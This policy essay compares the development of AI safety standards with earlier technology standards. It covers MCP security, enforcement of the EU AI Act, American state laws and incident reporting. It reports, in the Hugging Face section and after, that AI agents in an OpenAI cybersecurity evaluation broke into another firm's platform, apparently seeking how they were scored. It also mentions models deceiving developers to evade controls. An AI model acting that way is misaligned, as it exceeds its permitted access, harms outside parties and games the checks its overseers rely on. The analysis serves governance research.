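In April 2026 the security company OX Security reported a weakness in the official software kits for building MCP servers. Anthropic replied that the protocol trusts the settings on the user's side, so application developers are responsible for protecting them. One proposed fix would have stopped every existing server of the affected type from starting until its author updated it. Anthropic's position is consistent with the protocol's design, but it leaves the work to thousands of developers who may not know about the problem. Bucknall and colleagues don't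 claim to have measured how insecure MCP is overall, and a handful of incidents among tens of thousands of servers isn't enough to show it.

Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. Eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, each have a seat on its governing board, and the charter limits that membership level to eight. Members in the next tier share one seat, and those in the lower tiers have none. This structure could help the board agree on a security rule quickly, but the users who bear the risk, and most of the developers who would have to implement the rule, have no vote on the board.

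### Enforcement in the EU

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

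By December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for four months, too short a time to judge whether it will be stricter than the British regulator, which had not published a single case under its device law after 23 months. Before the Commission fines a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its response, so even a case opened in August might not have reached a fine yet.

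The Commission had already acted against an AI product under another law, the Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms. In January 2026 it opened an investigation of the social network X over Grok's sexualised images. The Act applied to Grok because xAI had built it into X, and would not have covered the same model sold as a separate program.

Standards affect EU enforcement indirectly, because once a company follows a cited standard, the authorities have to show that it breaks the law anyway. The provider of a recruitment system can now rely on EN 18286 for its quality management, but it has to show compliance itself on matters such as risk management and bias until standards for them arrive.

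### American state laws and California's suit against OpenAI

California's law on the most capable models took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework and explain how they have taken national and international standards into account. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

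The law thus makes a company's own promises enforceable, which addresses the main weakness of voluntary frameworks. But it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to outside testing before every release can be fined for skipping a test, while one that only says it will consider testing probably can't be. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

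New York passed a similar law in December 2025, effective 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These fines are small for the companies concerned. A developer with yearly revenue of $10 billion could face a fine of $300 million in the EU, 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that an attack by the company's agents on another firm was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Foreseeability is central to general negligence law, under which a state or a victim doesn't have to prove that a company broke a written standard, and a court decides what reasonable care required.

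Both sides in such a case can still use standards as evidence. A company can argue that it followed industry practice, and the other side can point to a safeguard that a published standard or the company's own framework recommends. There is no formal standard for containing AI agents during a test, so both sides would have to rely more on expert witnesses and other developers' practices. The judgment could become the first authoritative account of adequate containment, although that may take years.

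### What incident reports capture

Public databases of AI incidents, such as the AI Incident Database, collect reports of harm or near-harm involving AI, mostly from the press. Stanford University's *AI Index* counted 233 such incidents in 2024, up 56% from 2023. ChatGPT's weekly users tripled over roughly the same period, from 100 million to 300 million, so harm per user may well have fallen. Journalists had also become more interested in AI, which would raise the count even if nothing else had changed. The databases are useful for finding examples, but they can't show whether a standard has reduced harm.

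Reporting duties should eventually provide better data. Under the EU's code, the makers of the most capable models should report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to its emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. New York's limit will be 72 hours.

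But the definitions are narrow. In California, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around its controls counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state won't publish anonymised summaries until 2027, so outsiders have no official figures from the law's first year.

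Even good incident data would not yet be enough to test the existing standards. EN 304 223 has been available for only a year and EN 18286 for five months. Only a few hundred organisations hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. They are probably better run than most, so comparing them with other organisations would have the same problem as comparing audited and unaudited crypto projects.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

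In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. California's suit concerns this attack.

No formal standard specifically addressed this risk. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess and manage the risks of its AI systems, which would include this one, but it has no test for whether an evaluation is properly isolated. EN 304 223 comes closer because it covers the security of AI systems and what they can access, but ETSI wrote it for systems intended for real-world use, mainly to protect them from attackers. Here the attacker was an AI system that the company was still testing. EN 18286 covers providers of high-risk systems under the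 AI Act, so it doesn't apply to internal tests of a general-purpose model.

The EU's code is the closest match. Its safety chapter requires developers to assess risks including cyberattacks and loss of control, and OpenAI has signed it. OpenAI's own safety framework also covers the cyber abilities of its models. Both texts were in force when the intrusion happened, so the danger had already been recognized. However, the code lets developers choose many of their own safeguards, and neither text sets a threshold for containment that an outside tester could check.

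It is less clear whether the law required OpenAI to report the intrusion. The code's five-day limit for reporting serious breaches covers cyberattacks that involve a signatory's model, but OpenAI could dispute how far the code applies to an unreleased model. California's definition excludes a loss of control that injured nobody. Its deception clause might apply, but the state would have to show that the evaluation was not designed to provoke this behaviour and that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased.

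## Which patterns carry over to AI

Earlier technology standards can help predict AI safety standards only if what shaped them is also present in AI. With so few cases to compare, it is easy to mistake a coincidence for a cause.

### Few cases, chosen with hindsight

If someone proposes six patterns, and each has an even chance of turning up in any one case by luck, the chance that a given pattern appears in all three cases is one in eight. The chance that at least one of the six does is 55%. Finding the same pattern in devices, blockchains and the web is therefore weak evidence by itself. Comparisons within a case are stronger evidence. The Dutch trial shows how quarantine affects infected devices, regardless of what happened in other industries, and the differences between hosting companies are good evidence on free defaults.

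Researchers also know how their cases turned out when they choose them. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) draws lessons for AI from banking, workplace safety, cybersecurity, green buildings and medical devices, which were chosen because they have well-established standards. That is a sensible way to learn how successful standards work, but it can't show how often standards succeed. Connected devices, blockchains and the early web have the opposite bias, because they are notorious for security failures and so may make standards look slower and weaker than they usually are.

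People can also choose an analogy to suit a conclusion. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the American research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. Vermeer picked these four mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models. Those who compare AI with nuclear weapons tend to want an international inspection agency, while those who compare it with the internet tend to want openness and private leadership. The comparison with genetic engineering suggests a pause on research, like the one scientists agreed to in the 1970s.

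Vermeer finds no perfect match for AI among earlier technologies. If AI is very dangerous and takes huge resources to build, nuclear rules are the better guide. If AI poses little risk, the internet is the better guide, and if AI is dangerous but takes few resources to build, genetic engineering may be. Choosing an analogy therefore requires first deciding how dangerous AI is and how many resources it takes to build, and people can't answer either question from the history of another technology.

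Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, cite the internet as a success for private standards and recommend the same approach for AI, while Bucknall and colleagues cite it as a warning about security. Internet protocols did connect the world's computers, but they also left them insecure for decades, and the security record is more relevant to AI safety. But Mueller and Yoo reasonably argue that standards should be compared with real alternatives, not with an ideal. A slow standard may still be better than a slower or less informed law.

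### Formal standards arrive years after the technology

EN 303 645 came nearly four years after Mirai, TLS came almost ten years after Bellovin's paper, and ISO still has no standard for smart contract security. Standards committees are slow because their members must agree, and they can only agree on what they understand. AI standards face the same difficulty. Narayanan and colleagues attribute their slow start to the lack of an agreed definition of AI among experts and to the risk that a standard written for one type of system will soon be obsolete or fit few others.

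Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 people who write, use or compete with formal AI standards. Interviewees said an ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months. Some said efforts to include more people had slowed the work because newcomers reopened nearly settled questions. One estimated that a newcomer needs over 18 months to become comfortable with the process, which is longer than the shortest ISO project.

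The pattern of late standards carries over to AI in a narrower form. General standards for managing AI came fairly early, while standards for specific dangers are late or missing. ISO and IEC set up their AI committee five years before ChatGPT. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a collection of more than 1,400 AI-related standards and describes firms that don't know which rules to follow. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) similarly complains that fixed standards multiply, contradict one another and quickly go out of date.

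Roberts and Ziosi recommend that ISO and its peers cover "trailing-edge" issues, meaning well-understood ones such as management procedures, and leave "leading-edge" ones to industry consortia and government AI safety institutes, which can revise tests quickly. Unlike a shipping container, which needs only a standard for its dimensions and strength, an AI model also needs detailed technical specifications underneath the standard, because the methods for testing it keep changing.

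Their evidence comes from one issue, fairness in language models, where values differ between countries. One interviewee said that a standard built on an American rule of thumb for detecting hiring discrimination would be illegal to use in Britain. Containing an AI agent during a test raises fewer disputes over values, so a formal committee might handle it better than the fairness case suggests. The proposed division of labour also has a weakness, which the blockchain committee illustrates. A body that sticks to settled matters can publish for years without addressing the main danger, and nobody else has to address it.

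Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues at the software company Red Hat observe in *Building Trust* (2024) that security usually trails a technology by years and improves only after a major incident. They expected AI to follow the same course. The intrusion into Hugging Face could be such an incident, but their prediction is hard to disprove because it gives no date and doesn't define "major". A better test is how quickly rules follow. The British government published its draft device code 18 months after Mirai. If rules followed the Hugging Face intrusion at the same pace, a first draft on containing AI agents would appear by January 2028.

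### Voluntary uptake waits for a cheap tool or a new default

HTTPS spread to small sites when certificates became free and hosting companies installed them automatically. Other internet protocols without such help are still spreading slowly. The IETF standardised IPv6, the replacement for the internet's older numbering system, in 1998, but it still serves only about half of users, according to Bucknall and colleagues. This is mainly because IPv6 didn't work with the old system, so early adopters paid a great deal for little benefit.

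The pattern probably does carry over to the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Bucknall and colleagues suggest three measures modelled on those that helped HTTPS:

- Free, automatic scanning and certification of tool servers.
- Software kits that by default warn users when an agent connects to an unverified server.
- A requirement by large companies or government agencies that critical servers be certified.

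These can spread only safeguards that already exist, and Bucknall and colleagues note that many weaknesses in AI agents have no robust fix yet.

The pattern is less helpful for the most capable models. Let's Encrypt could automate certificates because whether someone controls a domain is a yes-or-no question that a program can check. Making a powerful model safe takes months of testing and may delay its release, and no free tool removes those burdens. Cihon, one of the more hopeful writers on AI standards, concedes that market forces are too weak to spread standards for basic research and other work that is far from being sold. Roberts and Ziosi likewise say that companies need outside pressure to adopt standards meant to prevent harm to others. Their interviewees said that some organisations had begun to use ISO/IEC 42001 but that these were exceptions.

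However, some AI safety measures benefit the buyer. An agent that deletes its owner's files is a worse product, whereas a hijacked camera still works for its owner. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to prevent everyday failures, and standards for preventing them could spread much as compatibility standards do. The incentive is weakest for harms to strangers, such as cyberattacks carried out with an AI's help.

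### Uptake jumps where one party can refuse

Browsers could reject a certificate authority, and Gmail could reject unsigned mail, because rejection hurt the other side more than complying did, compliance was easy to check, and few of their own users suffered. Chrome, for example, delayed its strongest warning until nearly every site had switched to HTTPS.

Several parties could play this role for AI.

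| Possible gatekeeper | What it could refuse | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of agent applications | Connections to unverified tool servers | No agreed way to verify a server |
| Cloud companies | Computing power to train or run a model | The largest also build their own models |
| Corporate and government buyers | The purchase | Buyers are scattered and often don't check |
| European Commission | Access to the EU market | Powers only four months old, and unclear reach over unreleased models |

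Makers of agent applications are the closest equivalent to browser makers, because a few companies could change a default for a very large number of users. They are also on MCP's governing board, so they could agree on a rule and enforce it in their own products.

AI buyers have less power than buyers in other industries. Roberts and Ziosi describe how a dominant retailer can force its suppliers to get certificates, as Walmart has. Developers sell general-purpose models to hospitals, banks and schools alike, and no single customer or sector is important enough to dictate terms. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws*, are more optimistic about procurement. Their precedent is the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components, which became a de facto requirement without a treaty, after a US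 executive order and later purchasing rules. But suppliers can generate that list automatically. Buying rules lapse easily when compliance takes work, as happened when some US agencies failed to inventory their connected devices.

The strongest objection is that some of the danger arises before there is a product for anyone to refuse. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in OpenAI's own evaluation, so no buyer or app store could have stopped them. A cloud company might have, or a regulator with access to internal tests. Vermeer's study of nuclear technology suggests another option, controlling physical inputs, because inspectors could track uranium far better than knowledge. The equivalent input for AI is specialised computing hardware, but controlling it works only while dangerous models can't be built without it.

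### Large firms comply and the tail does not

Makers of devices sold in large British shops were about twice as likely to have a disclosure policy as all the makers that Copper Horse checked. Big firms have lawyers, security staff and a reputation to protect. The same pattern holds in AI, where most leading Western developers have signed the EU's code of practice.

For devices, low uptake among smaller manufacturers mattered because attackers could build botnets from their products. The most capable AI models come from a few companies, so the danger from them is more concentrated and high uptake among large firms should count for more. This may be the most hopeful difference between AI and the earlier cases, because inspecting twenty developers would be far easier than inspecting the hundreds of device brands on sale in Britain.

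But one refusal can also matter more in a small group. Suppose nineteen developers each have a 1% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, and a twentieth, which ignores the rules, has a 10% chance. Although 95% of the developers follow the rules, the twentieth accounts for about a third of the expected accidents. This danger is more like Anderson and Moore's besieged city, with its one weak stretch of wall, than like a botnet. One large developer, Meta, has refused to sign the EU's code.

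AI also has a long tail of tens of thousands of tool servers and the companies that build products on other firms' models. The device record is probably a good guide for them. Smaller developers may also reach today's most dangerous capabilities later, at lower cost. Inspecting a few companies would then help only temporarily.

A company that signs a code does not necessarily help write standards. Cihon noted in 2019 that the leading AI laboratories were not taking part in standards work, and Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees still described OpenAI as largely absent. Older technology companies were very active, and some interviewees said these companies placed experts in several national delegations at once. The firms with the most relevant knowledge may therefore have less influence on formal standards than firms with more committee experience.

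### Narrow duties that someone can check do better

The British ban on shared passwords is easy to understand and test. Broad duties, such as having an adequate privacy policy, led to seals and certificates that were weak evidence of behaviour. This pattern holds only if the check is easy to carry out and passing it makes the harm less likely.

Computer security shows how hard it is to make a technology safe through standards and testing. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Baker traces the problem to the 1960s, when several people could first use one computer at the same time and intelligence agencies wanted to keep classified data from ordinary users. Many experts thought the solution was to set security standards and test systems against them. Sixty years later, Baker calls this "at best a partial success", though still the closest thing to an answer.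 Security testers had a fairly clear goal, which was to stop one user from reading another's files, whereas AI developers have no agreed test for whether a highly capable model is safe.

Wasi and colleagues explain why an ISO 27001-style certificate is not enough for AI. The procedures it covers change slowly, but a model's behaviour can change with an unfamiliar prompt or a new use that nobody tested. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees worried that a language model's certificate would soon lose its value because developers keep changing the models, and suggested certifying the organisation instead. That certificate would last longer but would be a less direct check on the harm a model can cause. Narayanan and colleagues prefer to set triggers for retesting a system as it changes, with more demanding tests where the risk is higher.

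Some AI safety duties are narrow enough to check today. A regulator can check whether a developer published its safety report before release, reported an incident on time or kept logs of an agent's actions. Outside testers could try to get out of a sealed test environment. Each of these checks makes a particular failure less likely or easier to notice, but none shows that a model is safe.

The main objection to narrow rules is that they leave gaps and go out of date. The British password ban, for example, did not cover Kimwolf. Mueller and Yoo point out that detailed specifications give clear guidance but become outdated sooner. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) says the EU's standards must combine detail and legal clarity with enough flexibility for new technology. A workable compromise might be a stable general duty with a short list of tests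 that a smaller group can revise, which is close to what Roberts and Ziosi propose.

A committee that can't agree on a test can also take a stricter approach and publish a standard that gives a certain kind of system no way to comply. This keeps the system off the market only if the law requires compliance, because companies can ignore a voluntary standard that excludes their product. The maker would then bear the consequences of not knowing how to test the system, whereas with connected devices the public mostly bore them. Even under the AI Act, a developer may try to prove compliance with the law without following the standard. The companies affected can also take part in drafting, and a consensus process gives them many chances to object.

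### Closing one route can move the harm

After American shops installed chip readers, card fraud grew online, and the largest botnets now spread more through software flaws than through passwords. This kind of shift happens when an attacker is looking for a way in and the next route takes little more effort than the one that closed.

People who misuse AI are opponents of this kind. If one company's model refuses to help with a cyberattack, an attacker can try another company's, or download a model and remove its safeguards. Encryption can also be copied, and Vermeer describes what happened when the United States restricted exports of strong encryption for about two decades. The controls probably slowed its spread, but determined foreign users got it anyway, and American software companies lost sales to foreign rivals. Some products also included a deliberately weak version for export, and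 in 2023 researchers were still finding flaws caused by this practice.

Fixing an accidental harm, such as bias in a recruitment system, doesn't push it elsewhere, because no one is trying to get around the rules. AI agents that pursue a goal by unexpected means fall between accidents and deliberate evasion. The agents in OpenAI's evaluation seemed to be seeking information about their scoring, and blocking one route to it may only lead such agents to try another. Standards for agents should therefore borrow more from computer security, which assumes an opponent, than from product safety.

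The objection is that closing one route to misuse still helps if the next one is harder to use, as with botnets. A company that hosts its own model can also see attempted misuse across all its customers, which no camera maker could do.

### Updates, costs and pace

Cameras sold before the British device law will stay in homes for years. But a company that runs an AI model on its own servers can replace it for every customer in a day, so a new safety rule could take effect almost at once. Models that people download are more like the cameras, since the developer can't recall the copies.

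Quick updates can also make safeguards less reliable. Bucknall and colleagues compare tricking an AI agent with phishing a person. People's susceptibility to scams changes little over time, so advice and defences against phishing stay useful. But the models behind agents change every few months, and each change can remove old weaknesses or introduce new ones, so a safeguard that worked before may need retesting within months.

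AI safety measures may also make a product less capable or delay it. Encrypting a web page adds a little computing and drove no readers away, but a developer that holds back a model for more testing, or restricts what its agents may do, can lose customers to a rival that doesn't. In Simcoe's terms, losing a fight over a standard is expensive and concessions may not make up for it, and these conditions make the fight long. OpenAI's clause about adjusting its safeguards if a competitor releases a risky system reflects the same pressure.

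Cihon's most ambitious argument addresses this problem. If rival laboratories and governments publicly commit to the same standard, each learns something about the others' practices without seeing their secrets, and has more room to be careful itself. International bodies can host the negotiations, and early agreement on definitions and measurements can lead to stricter commitments later, as it did for the ozone layer. To show that such bodies can reach the whole world, Cihon cites the spread of their cybersecurity practices to nearly 160 countries, but that figure includes any country with adopters, however well they perform. Nuclear agreements also relied on things that inspectors could count. Cihon's argument would be stronger if outsiders could verify which tests a laboratory had run, and a shared standard for keeping test records might be a more realistic first step than a shared limit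 on capabilities.

AI's faster pace makes delay more harmful. Vermeer cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easy to change when it is new and its risks are unclear, but hard to change once the risks are obvious. Bucknall and colleagues argue that MCP may soon reach the second stage. Each new server makes the protocol harder to change, and there are already tens of thousands of them. The web had nearly a decade between its launch and HTTPS. Faster adoption leaves less time to add security while change is still easy, although faster drafting, as with the EU's ten-month code, offsets some of this.

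### Checking one published timetable

Faveri and colleagues propose a five-year roadmap, with overlapping phases, for governments that want AI rules and standards to work together across borders. Because it is a plan, it probably allows for fewer setbacks than a forecast would. The dates here are calculated assuming the first month was December 2025, just after publication.

| Phase of the roadmap | Months | Dates | Nearest earlier intervals |
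|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations and early standards | 1–18 | December 2025 to May 2027 | 20 months from British code to European standard for devices, 11 for AI security; 3.1 years on average to draft a requested European standard |
| Adaptable frameworks and pilots | 12–36 | November 2026 to November 2028 | 5 years 6 months from British device code to law |
| Verification systems | 24–48 | November 2027 to November 2029 | 19 months from ISO/IEC 42001 to the rules for its certifiers; no US Cyber Trust Mark product after 3 years 5 months |
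| Cross-border integration and scaling | 36–60 | November 2028 to November 2030 | 7 years for device disclosure policies to rise from 10% to 41%; about 5 years for HTTPS to go from under half of Chrome page loads to nearly all |

The first phase is realistic for texts that start from a finished draft, but it is too short to cover everything the EU has requested, since its standards on bias and data quality are unlikely to take legal effect before autumn 2027. Two years for verification is possible for management systems, which already have certifiers, but looks optimistic for tests of model behaviour, because the testers would first have to agree on what to measure.

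Scaling is the least likely to happen on time. Only the Gmail rule and MCP spread widely within two years, and the Gmail rule had a gatekeeper while MCP had network effects. The device record suggests that, without a gatekeeper or network effects, a voluntary safety standard published in 2027 would have reached fewer than half of its intended users by 2034.

The roadmap covers AI in general, and the formal process for the most capable models has not started. If the Commission began preparing a request for standards in January 2027, they would be ready in early 2033 at its average of 6.1 years, or in early 2031 under its new four-year target. Drafters could probably save time by starting from the EU's existing code, as ETSI did with the British codes, but they would still need to define the thresholds and tests that the code left to developers.
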